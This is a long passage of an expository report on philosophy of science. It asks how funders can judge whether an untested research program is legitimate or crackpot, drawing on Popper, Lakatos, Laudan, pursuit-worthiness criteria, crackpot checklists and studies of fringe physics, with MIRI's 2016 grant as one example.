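# Telling an early legitimate research program from a crackpot one before results arrive

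## What is being judged, and the two ways to get it wrong

Government agencies, foundations and private donors often have to decide whether to fund a research program before it has produced anything that would settle its worth. The decision is hardest when the funder has only a written proposal and no training in the subject. Rereading the proposal does not help much, and asking specialists may not help either if the subject is so new or unusual that hardly anyone knows it well.

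Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaking organisation, published an account of one such decision in 2016. The applicant, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is a nonprofit that was doing mathematical research meant to reduce the risks of advanced AI. Open Philanthropy had technical advisers and commissioned reviews from eight academics, and one program officer spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda. The staff still wrote that they were not confident they fully understood the work, and that people clearly qualified to assess it were hard to find. They had considered a grant of about $1.5 million a year for two years, but recommended $500,000.

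### Legitimacy and truth

A funder in this position cannot know whether a program's central claim is true, since the money is supposed to pay for finding out. How the people behind it work is easier to observe. Call a program legitimate if its methods and conduct would let people find its errors, and crackpot if they shield its claims from correction. Neither word says whether the claim is true. ("Fringe" is a different word again. It means only that most specialists do not take a theory seriously.)

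Karl Popper, the philosopher who proposed falsifiability as the mark of science, began from the same separation. The historian Michael Gordin, in an essay for Boston Review adapted from his book *On the Fringe* (2021), quotes Popper's remark that "pseudoscience may happen to stumble on the truth", while science often errs. That gives four combinations:

| | Central claim right | Central claim wrong |
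|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | John Dalton's atomic theory, which chemists could check by weighing the elements in compounds | Phlogiston chemistry, which explained burning by the escape of a substance that does not exist |
| Crackpot | A dowser who announces water under a field, in a district with groundwater almost everywhere | An inventor of perpetual-motion machines who has a fresh excuse each time one stops |

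Legitimate programs that turn out to be wrong are the easiest to misclassify. Thomas Kuhn, in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), reported that the more closely historians study phlogiston chemistry or Aristotle's dynamics, the less they find that made those views unscientific in their time. On Kuhn's account, a theory does not become unscientific because scientists later discard it. The opposite case is the dowser whose well produces water. Nothing in the dowser's method depended on where the water was, so the success is no reason to hire the dowser in a drier district.

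This report defines legitimacy by conduct rather than by Popper's test, which looks simpler, mainly because it is easy to make a testable claim. The philosopher Larry Laudan objected in 1983, in a passage that Gordin's essay quotes, that flat-Earthers, astrologers and perpetual-motion builders all pass Popper's test as soon as they name some observation, however improbable, that would change their minds. How they respond if that observation is made is a better guide, but it can't be learned from the theory itself.

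Luck and timing are both reasons not to grade a program by how it turned out. Fischer (2026), in *Scientific Promise*, distinguishes *ex-ante* judgements of a project, based on what people know before the work, from *post-hoc* judgements, made once its value is plain. Only an ex-ante judgement can guide the first grant. Someone who grades a past decision by today's knowledge risks faulting a funder for lacking evidence that did not yet exist.

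Outcomes are also an incomplete guide because the history of science over-represents ideas that somebody backed. A program that nobody funded has no outcome, or has a thin record that reflects neglect as much as any fault in the idea. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend, whom Fischer quotes, complained that people who want a guarantee of performance before supporting an idea are asking for something that only the research can supply. Outcomes still matter for a renewal, when the funder has a track record to look at. But for cases like continental drift, the bacterial theory of ulcers or cold fusion, the useful exercise is to work out what an outsider could have seen at the time.

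### Accepting a theory and pursuing it

In 1977 Laudan distinguished between accepting a theory, which means treating it as if it were true, and pursuing it, which means working on it. In *Rationally warranted promise*, Duerr and Fischer (2025) borrow a list of what that work includes from the philosopher Peter Achinstein: stating the idea precisely, relating it to other hypotheses, applying it to new areas, drawing out its consequences and testing them. A scientist can do all of this without believing the idea.

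Laudan needed the distinction to address what philosophers call the problem of innovation. A new theory has, almost by definition, been tested and developed less than its established rival. If scientists worked only on theories they had good reason to accept, no new theory would ever get the work that might make it acceptable. Laudan's example is Dalton's atomic theory. When Dalton proposed it, chemists already had the theory of elective affinities, which explained reactions by the tendency of some elements to bond with certain others and had a century of support. Dalton's theory had serious problems, but it also predicted that substances combine in fixed ratios by weight, which gave chemists the definite task of working out relative atomic weights. A chemist of the time could sensibly have spent years working on atomic theory while still thinking the theory of affinities was better supported.

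*Experiment and the Pursuit of Ugly Models* (2025) points out that pursuit can't just be acceptance with a lower bar, because lowering the bar leaves the ranking of theories unchanged, and scientists would always pursue the best-established one. A solution can also be well accepted and leave little to pursue. Fischer takes an example from Thomas Nickles, who contrasted David Hilbert's work on the algebraic theory of invariants with Watson and Crick's structure of DNA. Both solved long-standing problems. Hilbert's solution more or less finished its subject, whereas the structure of DNA suggested how genes copy themselves and opened a new field.

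Philosophers call an idea that deserves further work *pursuit-worthy*. They disagree about the criteria, but mostly agree that the answer depends on who would pursue the idea. Šešelja, Kosolosky and Straßer, in *The Rationality of Scientific Reasoning in the Context of Pursuit*, say that pursuing X is rational for Y exactly when doing so serves a set of goals Z, where Y might be one scientist, a research centre or a whole field. The answer can also depend on cost. In their example, one of the two most promising theories would use up a centre's entire budget, while the other would leave enough money for a third, somewhat less promising theory. The centre may do better by pursuing the two cheaper theories.

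Whether a program is legitimate and whether it is worth pursuing are different questions, and a funder needs to answer both. An honest program may cost more than it could return. A promising idea may have advocates who refuse all correction, in which case it makes more sense to fund someone else to work on it.

The distinction between accepting a theory and pursuing it also affects how a funder should read expert advice. Lichtenstein (2021), in *(Mis)Understanding scientific disagreement*, used cases from sixteenth-century astronomy and twentieth-century geology and biology to argue that many apparent disputes over which theory is best supported are really about which will be best later, or which addresses the more important questions. If so, a reviewer who writes "I don't believe this" may have judged whether to accept the theory when the funder needed to know whether to pursue it.

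### Research without a paradigm

Expert advice is most useful where experts share standards. Kuhn used *paradigm* to mean a scientific achievement that a whole community recognises and uses, for a time, as a source of model problems and solutions. Newton's *Opticks* served as one for the study of light in the eighteenth century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* notes that Kuhn also used the word more broadly, for the theories, instruments, values and metaphysical assumptions that a community shares.

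A field is *pre-paradigmatic* when it lacks agreed concepts, methods and standards for judging progress. Before Newton, by Kuhn's account, some writers thought light was particles coming off bodies, some thought it was a change in the medium between the body and the eye, and others thought it involved something the eye sent out. Each writer had to rebuild the subject from its foundations, and addressed much of the argument to rival schools. Kuhn insisted that these people were scientists, though he thought that together they produced "something less than science". They could still make real discoveries. In the eighteenth century, one school of electrical researchers thought electricity was a fluid. Their theory explained attraction and repulsion poorly, but it led several of them to try to bottle the fluid, which resulted in the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge.

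Rival schools, private vocabularies and quarrels over fundamentals don't help an outsider much, because they are normal in a young science and also to be expected around a crackpot. The label "pre-paradigmatic" explains why a legitimate program might lack the usual credentials, but a crackpot can claim the label just as easily.

Agent foundations, the research on which MIRI's 2016 application mainly rested, is a present-day example. It seeks mathematical accounts of agency, reasoning and goals, in the hope that these will help people align AI (build AI systems that reliably pursue beneficial goals). Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, set out its founding list of problems. One is how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements when it lacks the computing power to prove them. Their model was Claude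 Shannon's 1950 description of chess as a search through a tree of possible moves. Nobody could build the full tree, but programmers could see from the description what a practical chess program had to approximate. Alex Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, describes the daily work as reading mathematics, thinking and trying to prove theorems, and sees no use for experiments in it. *Pre-paradigmatic*, a short note from Dovetail, a research group in the field, says that researchers broadly agree on a cluster of problems but lack generally agreed concepts, theories and methods for attacking them. The field is small. Iliad's *Announcing Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* gives an expected attendance of about 35 for its March 2026 conference.

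### The two errors

In this section, a program is good if it is legitimate and worth its cost, judged on what people could know at the time, and bad otherwise. A funder can make a mistake by backing a bad program or rejecting a good one. Backing a good program that later fails is not a mistake. Some such failures are a normal part of research.

The first error wastes money and the working years of the people it pays. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, whose work is Duerr and Fischer's starting point, complained of an "overwhelming flood" of hypotheses, each expensive to check, so a grant to a bad program is also money that another program did not get. The error can also harm neighbouring work. Open Philanthropy worried that MIRI's way of communicating had made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem MIRI worked on, and some reluctant to study AI risk for fear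 of the association.

The second error loses whatever the program would have found. Nobody sees this loss, because work that never happened leaves no record, and the funder rarely bears the consequences. How bad the loss is depends partly on whether someone else might fund the program. Open Philanthropy made its grant to MIRI despite "strong reservations" about the research, partly because support could be very valuable if the work was better than it looked, especially since traditional funders were unlikely to provide it.

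That is a reasonable argument, but it needs a limit, because crackpots usually promise enormous benefits too. The size of the promised benefit helps a funder estimate how much would be lost by refusing a good program, but it is not evidence that the program is good.

### A worked example

This example uses illustrative numbers that nobody has measured. Suppose a funder receives 1,000 proposals and 5% of them are good (the *base rate*). Suppose also that some visible sign, such as serious criticism by independent specialists, appears in 80% of good programs and 20% of bad ones. The sign's *likelihood ratio* is 80 divided by 20, or 4, meaning it appears four times as often in good programs as in bad ones.

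| Proposals | Good | Bad | Share that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| With the first sign | 40 | 190 | about 17% |
| With the first sign and an independent second sign of equal strength | 32 | 38 | about 46% |
| With the first sign and a second that merely repeats it | 40 | 190 | about 17% |

The same calculation is quicker in odds. A program starts with odds of 1 to 19 of being good. One sign that sounds impressive multiplies those odds by 4, giving 4 to 19, or 4 chances in 23, which is about 17%. A second such sign multiplies them by 4 again, giving 16 to 19, or about 46%, so the program is still slightly more likely to be bad than good.

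The second multiplication is valid only if the signs are independent, meaning that the first sign doesn't make the second more likely among good programs or among bad ones. Two newspaper articles that praise a program based on the same press release are not independent, so the second adds no evidence. Most real pairs of signs are partly independent. If 90% of the good programs with the first sign also show the second, and 60% of the bad ones do, the second sign multiplies the odds by only 1.5, and the chance that the program is good rises from 17% to 24%.

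In the table, a funder who backs every program with the first sign makes 190 bad grants and turns away 10 good programs. Requiring both independent signs cuts the bad grants to 38 but raises the number of good programs turned away to 18. Which policy is better depends on what a good program is worth. If every grant costs the same and bad programs return nothing, the first policy, under which 17% of funded programs are good, breaks even when a good program is worth about six times its cost. Under the second policy that share rises to 46%, so a good program needs to be worth only a little over twice its cost.

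The base rate matters as much as the sign. If one proposal in five were good, perhaps because the funder had invited only applicants with a record of sound work, the first sign alone would raise a proposal's chance of being good to 50%. If only one in a hundred were good, the same sign would raise it to about 4%.

Readers of Altair's essay argued over a similar point in the comments. One objected that people remember the few pieces of pure mathematics that later proved useful and forget the great majority that never did, so famous successes make the approach look better than it is. Another replied that most experiments are forgotten too, and that a base rate leaves out how valuable the successes are. Both points fit the arithmetic, since the base rate determines how many failures to expect and the value of a success determines how many a funder can afford. But a list of successes can at best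 supply the 80% in the example. To get the 20%, someone has to count how many bad programs showed the same sign.

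## What philosophers say makes an untested idea worth pursuing

The worked example assumed that good programs show some visible sign more often than bad ones. Philosophers of science have proposed many such signs, but they drew most of them from famous theories that succeeded. It also matters to a funder what an evaluator must know to use a sign, and whether it can be used to judge a program that has no results yet.

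### Falsifiability

Popper held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. He contrasted general relativity, which would have been contradicted if starlight had not bent by the predicted amount at the 1919 eclipse, with Alfred Adler's psychology, which seemed to him able to explain any human behaviour. He also proposed a rule that people may rescue a theory from a failed test with an extra assumption only if the assumption makes the theory easier to test.

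To apply the criterion, an evaluator has to know what the theory implies, which is difficult. Fleisher points out in *Pursuit and Inquisitive Reasons* (2022) that a theory makes concrete predictions only in combination with other assumptions, such as assumptions about instruments, and scientists need confidence in those before they can learn much from a test.

Falsifiability lets in too much, as Laudan showed with the example of flat-Earthers. It can also exclude a framework that people are still developing. Atomism, for example, ruled out hardly any observations for most of its history. Popper recognized this and accepted that such untestable ideas, which he called metaphysical research programmes, could guide science until someone made them testable. A program with no results may therefore fail the criterion only because it is new.

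Fleisher makes a more modest claim about testability, that it is a strong reason to work on a theory but only weak evidence that the theory is true. Most testable theories are false, but testing one teaches people something whichever way the test comes out. That is useful to a funder, who is paying to find out whether the theory is true.

### Progress over time

Imre Lakatos, a student of Popper's ideas who became one of their main critics, thought we should judge a series of theories rather than a single theory. A research programme, in his sense, has a hard core of claims that its members agree not to give up, and a belt of surrounding assumptions that they adjust when predictions fail. It also has a "positive heuristic", a set of hints about what to work on next. The programme is progressive if the adjustments lead to new predictions and some of those come true. It is degenerating if the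 adjustments only explain away failures.

Newtonian astronomy shows both outcomes. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's laws and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 they found Neptune. When Mercury strayed too, Urbain Le Verrier, who had predicted Neptune's position, proposed unseen matter close to the Sun. At the time, this proposal looked much like the earlier one, but nobody found the matter, and in 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with a different theory of gravity.

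Lakatos's standards are hard to apply early, because a program with no results has no series of adjustments to look at, and even an established one may be only temporarily stuck. Paul Feyerabend argued in 1970 that if scientists may wait for a degenerating program to recover, they may always wait a little longer. Without a time limit, no one is ever obliged to stop. Lakatos accepted that a scientist could rationally stay with a degenerating program, provided the scientist admitted the risk, but he thought journals could refuse to publish the papers and foundations could refuse to fund the work. Feyerabend replied in effect that scientists would then be stopped by these institutions rather than by Lakatos's standards.

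The lack of a time limit is less damaging for a funder than for a theory of rationality, because a grant has an end date (a later section covers funding in stages). But running out of money doesn't show whether the program was a bad one.

In *Judging the Worth of Pursuing*, Penn and Bauer (2025) also look at how a project changes over time in response to experiments, observations and neighbouring models. They compare Ptolemaic astronomy with modern pseudoscientific geocentrism. Both put the Earth at the centre, so the difference lies in whether the people involved let observation change what they do.

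Laudan thought it was a mistake to look for a line between science and pseudoscience. In a 1983 essay he argued that a useful criterion would have to give conditions that all sciences meet and all non-sciences fail, and that the activities people call scientific are too varied for such conditions to exist. He wrote that words like "pseudoscience" "do only emotive work for us", and he wanted people to ask instead how well the evidence supports a particular claim. That is good advice for deciding whether to accept a claim, but it doesn't help a funder judge an idea that hasn't been tested.

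In an earlier proposal, from 1977, Laudan said that it is always rational to pursue a research tradition that is solving problems faster than its rivals, even if it has solved fewer in total. Galileo's physics, for example, explained less than Aristotle's, but it quickly solved several problems that the Aristotelians had failed to solve. To use this criterion, an evaluator must be able to tell solved problems from ones that have only been relabelled, and must know which problems matter.

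A program's rate of progress also depends on how many people work on it. Duerr and Fischer cite general relativity, which flourished for about a decade after 1915 and stagnated from roughly 1925 to 1955 before reviving. If a high rate of progress were necessary for pursuit, physicists in 1940 should not have worked on it. Šešelja notes in *Epistemic Evaluation in the Context of Pursuit and in the Argumentative Approach to Methodology* that Laudan offered his rule only as a sufficient condition. The example therefore does not refute the rule, but the rule supports only whichever tradition is currently progressing fastest. It gives no guidance on the others, including programs that have not started and so have no rate of progress.

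### Is integrated information theory pseudoscience?

A recent dispute over consciousness shows how falsifiability works when specialists disagree. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed integrated information theory in 2004. He starts from features he thinks every experience has, such as being unified, and infers what a physical system needs to have them. The theory equates the amount of consciousness with a quantity called phi, roughly how much the causal workings of a whole system exceed those of its parts. Nobody can calculate phi for a brain, because the number of ways to divide a system increases too rapidly with its size. The theory also implies that a simple grid of logic gates could be conscious while doing nothing useful. When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson offered such a system as a refutation in 2014, Tononi accepted the implication.

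In June 2023 the Cogitate Consortium presented early results from an experiment that tested integrated information theory against a rival, global neuronal workspace theory, which holds that people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely among its regions. Three months later 124 researchers signed an open letter, *The Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness as Pseudoscience*. They objected that the experiment tested predictions with little logical connection to the theory's core ideas, though they did not question the experimenters' skill. They said the theory should be labeled pseudoscience until somebody could test it as a whole. The philosopher David Chalmers, who thinks the theory has many problems, compared the charge to dropping a nuclear bomb over a regional dispute.

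The consortium published its full results in Nature in April 2025. Advocates of both theories had agreed on the predictions in advance. The researchers showed 256 people images such as faces, objects and letters for varying lengths of time and recorded their brain activity by three methods. As integrated information theory predicted, activity towards the back of the brain carried information about the image, and some of it lasted as long as the image did. The theory also predicted that regions at the back of the brain would stay synchronised while the image was visible, but they did not. Advocates of the workspace theory expected a burst of activity when the image vanished, but it was mostly missing.

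An observation did contradict a prediction, but this did not settle whether the theory is falsifiable. In *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?* (2025), a commentary in Nature Neuroscience, a large group of critics maintained that the theory's core claims remain untestable. Tononi and colleagues replied in the same issue, in *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?*, that the real clash was between a paradigm that starts from what brains compute and one that starts from experience. In a third commentary, Alex Gomez-Marin and Anil Seth urged both camps to stop the name-calling.

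The critics have a point about the logic. To derive predictions about brain scans from phi, the theory's advocates had to assume where in the brain phi is highest and how it would show up. When a prediction fails, they can give up one of those assumptions and keep the core theory. But Lakatos would expect that of any research programme, including the workspace theory, whose own failure led to no comparable letter. Tononi also makes a riskier prediction, that switching off neurons that were already silent should change a person's experience, because silent neurons still belong to the causal structure. Most rival theories do not imply this, so an experiment on it would test the core of his theory more directly.

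An outsider reading all this in 2025 would have found well-qualified people who agreed about the data but disagreed about whether it counted. The outsider could not have used Popper's criterion to decide who was right, but could more easily have judged how the theory's advocates had behaved. They had committed themselves to predictions that their rivals could inspect, and then put their names to the paper that reported a failure. That counts towards legitimacy as this report defines it, though it would count for more if the failure had put the theory's core claims at risk.

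### Four signs of a promising theory

Šešelja and Christian Straßer designed their criteria from the start for judging whether a theory is worth pursuing. They took the philosopher Laurence BonJour's account of what makes a set of beliefs coherent and adapted it to early-stage theories. They compare such a theory to a painter's sketch. It would be silly to mark a sketch down for having less colour than a finished painting, but one can ask whether it does something the finished paintings don't, and whether the painter has a way to continue it.

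*Potential explanatory power* means that the theory already offers some significant explanations. An explanation is significant if it covers something that rival theories explain badly or not at all, or if it handles one of the field's standard problems in a new way. Copernicus did the second when he derived the planets' apparent motions from the motion of the Earth, although the older astronomy could accommodate all the observations he had. Unexplained anomalies do not count against a theory at this stage.

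*Potential inferential density* refers to how closely a theory's ideas are connected. A theory is more promising if a small, unified set of hypotheses provides most of its explanations. Links to other theories also help, particularly if those theories are well established or the dominant rival has failed to connect with them. An analogy can be such a link, as when Christiaan Huygens used water and sound waves to work out how light might behave.

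Under *potential consistency*, freedom from internal contradiction counts in a theory's favour, but a theory that contradicts itself can still be worth pursuing. Niels Bohr's model of the atom combined classical and quantum principles that contradicted each other, and physicists kept it because its predictions were far better than anyone else's. Conflict with the dominant rival theory doesn't count against a new theory, because the conflict disappears if the new theory replaces its rival. Agreement with established theories in other fields does count in the new theory's favour.

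*Programmatic character* makes up for what the theory can't do yet. The researchers need a framework and methods that let them continue despite the known problems and work towards solving them. Bohr, for example, planned a series of gradually improved models. Šešelja finds the same quality in Alfred Wegener's early work on continental drift, which has its own section below.

A strength under one heading can offset a weakness under another. Bohr's work contained contradictions, but it also offered excellent predictions and a plan for further work. Immanuel Velikovsky claimed that Venus had passed close to the Earth a few thousand years ago and caused events such as the parting of the Red Sea. His claim conflicts with Newtonian mechanics, but on Šešelja's account that alone was not enough to dismiss him. He also had no sound method for going further, and the myths he explained were ones that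 historians had no reason to treat as events.

The standard rises with time. At first a program only has to show promise. Later the researchers must either deliver some of what their plan led people to expect, such as better explanations or fewer contradictions, or extend the plan to problems it didn't originally cover. This is close to Lakatos's view, except that this account can also be used to judge a program when it starts.

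Šešelja judges a theory against what she calls the cognitive horizon, meaning the problems, methods and accepted results of the field at the time, so an evaluator has to know the field well. Someone who doesn't know which problems are standard, or how badly rival theories explain them, cannot tell a significant explanation from an ordinary one. In a pre-paradigmatic field, even specialists may not agree on what the standard problems are.

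### Weighing promise against cost

Duerr and Fischer widen the list and consider both the benefits of pursuing an idea and the effort it takes. The benefits are virtues the theory might come to have, such as accuracy, explanatory power, the ability to unify separate phenomena, and fertility in suggesting new work. The effort is mainly mental, and an idea takes less of it if it is simple, connects with things scientists already know, or comes with clear hints about what to do next. Pursuing an idea can bring some benefits even if the idea fails. Before the Large Hadron Collider found the Higgs boson in 2012, physicists could argue that the machine would teach them something important whether or not the particle existed.

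Evaluators have no formula for combining these virtues, so they weigh them by judgement. They check their weights against past theories that they regard as models of good science and against their general views about how science works, and they adjust the weights, the choice of models and the general views until all three fit together. Two careful people can still disagree without either being irrational. Šešelja and colleagues point out that if one theory does better on one criterion and its rival on another, an evaluator with no reason to put either criterion first has no basis for ranking the theories. Reviewers may therefore split over a proposal only because it is strong in one respect and weak in another.

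Duerr and Fischer say the evaluator needs up-to-date scientific knowledge and a practical understanding of research, and must be impartial and honest, which rules out an "otherworldly bureaucrat." A funder from outside the subject will find it difficult to choose such a person. Duerr and Fischer also expect most evaluators to pick similar models of good science, such as relativity or the modern synthesis in evolutionary biology. That seems reasonable for physics. In a young field with no agreed successes, however, evaluators have to borrow models from other fields, and a mathematician and an experimentalist will borrow different ones.

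DiMarco and Khalifa's *Sins of inquiry* (2022) avoids some of the weighing by treating research as asking and answering questions under certain norms, and criticising a pursuit that breaches those norms. This may help a funder screen out bad proposals. Duerr and Fischer object that it gives little help in choosing between two projects that each have some faults, which is the usual situation.

### Are there any minimum criteria?

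In 2022 the philosopher Jamie Shaw, drawing on Feyerabend, questioned whether any criteria can identify which untested ideas are worth pursuing. *What Should We Do in Science?* (2022), a post on the University of Turku's Futures of Science blog, reproduces his list of seven competing criteria and his main objection to them. Every criterion measures a new idea against a present benchmark, such as an accepted theory or a recognised problem, but research can overturn that benchmark, and the project under review may be the research that does so. If it is, people will have the proper standard for judging the project only after carrying it out.

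Galileo's telescope illustrates the worry. When he first reported what he had seen, astronomers had no theory of lenses that justified trusting the instrument. Kepler soon supplied one, and the study of lenses became an important part of optics partly because of Galileo's discoveries. A reviewer who required such a theory first would have blocked the work that led to it. In *Fringe Theories*, Gradowski (2024) similarly argues for tolerating even very strange theories, as a later section discusses.

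Virmajoki (2023), in *Pursuitworthiness in the scheme of futures*, replies that nobody needs to predict the future of science to prepare for several possible futures. Continuing to work on alternative theories is sensible if the accepted ones might collapse but wasteful if they never will, so the value of a criterion for pursuit depends on which futures one wants to be ready for. Virmajoki also notes that Shaw himself thinks decision-makers do reasonably well in some settings. The Turku post answers more concretely that nobody can predict whether fusion power will ever be profitable, but people can estimate whether a planned experiment is good enough to show whether it will.

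Curtis-Trudel, Roe and Voudouris (2025), in *How deep learning can justify pursuit, and why it matters*, drop minimum criteria but keep the cost-benefit reasoning. In their model, which extends one by the philosopher Rune Nyrup, pursuing an idea can end with scientists accepting it, rejecting it or remaining undecided. Each outcome has some value for knowledge, and the expected value of pursuit is the sum of these values, each multiplied by its probability. The idea's worth is this expected value minus the expected cost, which here includes money and equipment as well as effort.

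To illustrate what the model adds, suppose that accepting an idea is worth 10 units, rejecting it 4 and remaining undecided 0, with 2 units subtracted for the resources each program uses.

| Program | Chance of acceptance | Chance of rejection | Chance of no decision | Expected value | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable | 10% | 60% | 30% | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| Shielded from correction | 10% | 0% | 90% | 1.0 | −1.0 |

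Both programs are equally likely to end in acceptance, but only the checkable one is worth funding, and most of its value comes from the chance of finding out that the idea is wrong. This is Fleisher's point about testability, expressed in numbers. It also explains why a funder should care about legitimacy even when both programs promise the same discovery.

The model does not fully answer Shaw's objection, because its probabilities and values have to come from somebody's present beliefs, which bring in today's benchmarks. But it does remove the requirement that every proposal meet a minimum standard. A conflict with accepted theory lowers one of the estimates, and a cheap test or a very valuable outcome can make up for it. Shaw's objection does not rule out that kind of comparison, because a funder with a fixed budget has to compare proposals somehow.

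### What a non-specialist can apply unaided

Someone without training in the field can't apply most of these criteria, including explanatory power, links to other theories, agreement with established results and the rate of problem solving. A layperson can check a reviewer's financial interests and institutional ties, which covers part of the impartiality that Duerr and Fischer require, but can't easily check the reviewer's competence.

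A non-specialist can see whether a proposal names a result that would count against it. But as the quarrel over consciousness showed, that result may not really damage the central claim, so the funder should ask a specialist with no stake in the answer whether it would. A non-specialist can also see whether the researchers list their known problems and say how they plan to tackle each one, which is the visible part of what Šešelja calls programmatic character. Judging whether the plan could work takes expertise.

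Neither sign is hard to fake. An inventor of perpetual-motion machines can write as neat a list of milestones as anyone. A record of keeping to them is harder to fake and takes less expertise to read. A reviewer can compare last year's proposal with this year's report and check whether the researchers mention the results they promised, admit the ones that went wrong and change their claims to match. Lakatos, Šešelja and Penn and Bauer all give weight to this kind of change over time. However, a program applying for its first grant may have no earlier proposal to compare.

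## Checklists of warning signs and field studies of fringe science

A funder with no earlier proposal to compare might try something quicker, such as a list of habits that crackpots share. Scientists have been writing these lists since at least the 1950s. The lists are attractive because a reader can apply many of the items without understanding the theory.

### Three checklists

*Pathological Science* (Langmuir, 1968), the transcript of a 1953 talk, is about honest scientists who fool themselves. In 1929 two physicists at Columbia University, Bergen Davis and A. H. Barnes, reported that alpha particles picked up electrons only when the electrons moved at a few exact speeds. Barnes counted faint flashes on a screen in a dark room while an assistant set the voltage that controlled the speed. Irving Langmuir, a chemist who later won a Nobel Prize, visited the laboratory and whispered to the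 assistant to change the voltage without telling Barnes. After that, Barnes's counts had nothing to do with the voltage. When Langmuir told him he had never measured anything, Barnes immediately blamed gas in the tube.

Langmuir compared this with N-rays and with mitogenetic rays, which growing plants supposedly gave off. The French physicist René Blondlot reported N-rays in 1903 and kept measuring them after a visitor had secretly removed the prism from his apparatus. Langmuir listed six symptoms. The effect is barely detectable, and it stays the same size however strong its cause is. Its discoverers claim great accuracy, offer fantastic theories that go against experience, and meet criticism with excuses made up on the spot. Support grows until about half of the people involved believe in the effect, then dwindles to nothing.

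In *A Measure for Crackpots*, a paper for the American research organisation RAND, Gruenberger (1962) tried to turn such judgements into a score. His 13 items include whether other people can verify the work, whether it makes predictions and whether it leads to anything further. Others are humility, paranoia and the "Fulton non sequitur", the argument that people laughed at Robert Fulton's steamboat too. He scored three types of people: the universally recognised scientist, the widely discredited crackpot, and advocates of extrasensory perception, whose status he considered still open to debate.

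The mathematical physicist John Baez wrote a more humorous list, *The Crackpot Index*. NZ Skeptics reprinted an early version under that title in 1993, when it was circulating on electronic bulletin boards. The 1998 version starts everyone at minus 5 points and adds 5 for each word in capital letters, 10 for each new term left undefined and 40 for comparing yourself to Galileo. The highest penalty, 50 points, is for claiming a revolutionary theory without giving any concrete testable predictions.

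The items fall roughly into three groups:

| List | Presentation | Conduct | The work itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langmuir | Claims of great accuracy | Excuses thought up on the spot | Faint effects that do not grow with their cause; theories contrary to experience |
| Gruenberger | Communication, humility, paranoia, the Fulton non sequitur | Public verifiability, controlled experiments, open-mindedness | Predictions, simplicity, fruitfulness |
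| Baez | Capital letters, misspelt names, comparisons with Galileo | Keeping to a statement after careful correction; asking correspondents for secrecy | False or inconsistent statements; no testable predictions |

The items about presentation are the easiest for an outsider to check, but they have the least to do with legitimacy. Most of the 36 items for which Baez adds points concern how people write about themselves and their critics. Repeating a false statement after careful correction adds only 5 points, while mentioning Galileo adds 40. Baez was joking, but a funder who used his weights seriously would mostly be scoring how applicants present themselves.

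Some warning signs would also count against any young field. Skepticblog's *Martin Gardner’s Signs of a Crank* (2010) warns about scientists who invent their own terminology, then concedes that every new science needs names. It defends the warning by arguing that crank theories with made-up names far outnumber legitimate new sciences. That may be true, but it is a claim about the base rate, and the post gives no count.

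### Did anyone test the lists?

None of the three authors reports trying his list on a new mix of good and bad programs. Gruenberger scored three types of people, but he had written the list to separate two of them, and the third type had no agreed answer to compare with his score. Langmuir applied his symptoms beyond his three original cases, to extrasensory perception, flying saucers and a supposed method of chemical analysis called the Allison effect, but he already disbelieved all of these. (Others have since extended the label, as Berkeley Lab's *Pathological Science* does to cold fusion.) To work out a likelihood ratio, someone would also have to count how often good programs show the same symptoms.

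A member of Langmuir's audience came close to raising this problem when he pointed out that the criteria fitted relativity very well, since its supporters relied on measuring a tiny fraction of a degree near the bright disk of the Sun. Langmuir replied that the resemblance was superficial and that time would settle such questions. The first evidence that X-rays are waves had also looked doubtful, he said, but within three or four years physicists were measuring their wavelengths precisely. He admitted that "you can't do that while the thing is growing", but a funder has to decide at that stage.

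His own cases are more complicated than the list suggests. In December 1930 a chemist gave Fred Allison, the discoverer of the Allison effect, twelve solutions identified only by number, and Allison got all twelve right in three hours. Wendell Latimer, a chemist at the University of California, learned the method and used it to report a rare form of hydrogen, but he could never repeat the result. So a bogus effect can pass a blind test, and one success should count for less than repeated successes by other people.

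Davis and Barnes, by contrast, show the risk of judging researchers too harshly by their early behavior. They published their effect despite Langmuir's visit and his 22-page letter, but in 1931 they reported that they could not reproduce it and that the power of suggestion might have influenced their counts. Someone judging them by Barnes's excuses in the laboratory would not have expected this correction.

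### Fieldwork among fringe physicists

For *Demarcating Fringe Science for Policy* (Collins, Bartlett and Reyes-Galindo, 2017), Andrew Bartlett interviewed 17 active fringe physicists in Britain, the United States and Australia, and observed three conferences. The team also consulted a database in which dissident scientists list themselves and one another. In 2014 it listed 2,290 people, whose average age was 65.1, while the average for permanent academic physicists in Britain was 44.7 for men and 40.6 for women. Their most common interest was relativity, followed by "new energy".

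Retired people have time for unpaid work and no career to risk, which probably explains much of the age gap. Many of the others were engineers. But of the 23 presenters on one conference's programme, at least nine had doctoral-level degrees in physics or a related subject, and a few held university posts. Some people at these meetings blamed the rejection of their ideas on conspiracies, including antisemitic ones. Collins and colleagues stress that such features describe only part of the fringe, and they do not use age or profession to define it.

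They looked instead at what people are trying to do when they do science. Two of their eight characteristics belong to ordinary science: a community with shared standards and some authority, and individuals who push against it. Kuhn called the balance between the two the "essential tension". The other six mark various kinds of fringe activity by family resemblance, so a fringe group need not have all six.

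*Pathological individualism* is individual brilliance without any recognition that scientists have to answer to a community. The Natural Philosophy Alliance, which organised one of the conferences, said it accepted no authorities in science "except logic and empirical data". Collins and colleagues point out that, under this rule, nobody could trust anyone else's observations or calculations. Each delegate had a separate theory, such as an expanding Earth or an electric universe, and the organisation split in two in 2014. One interviewee complained that members arrive "believing they're the new Einstein" and will never organise around a single theory.

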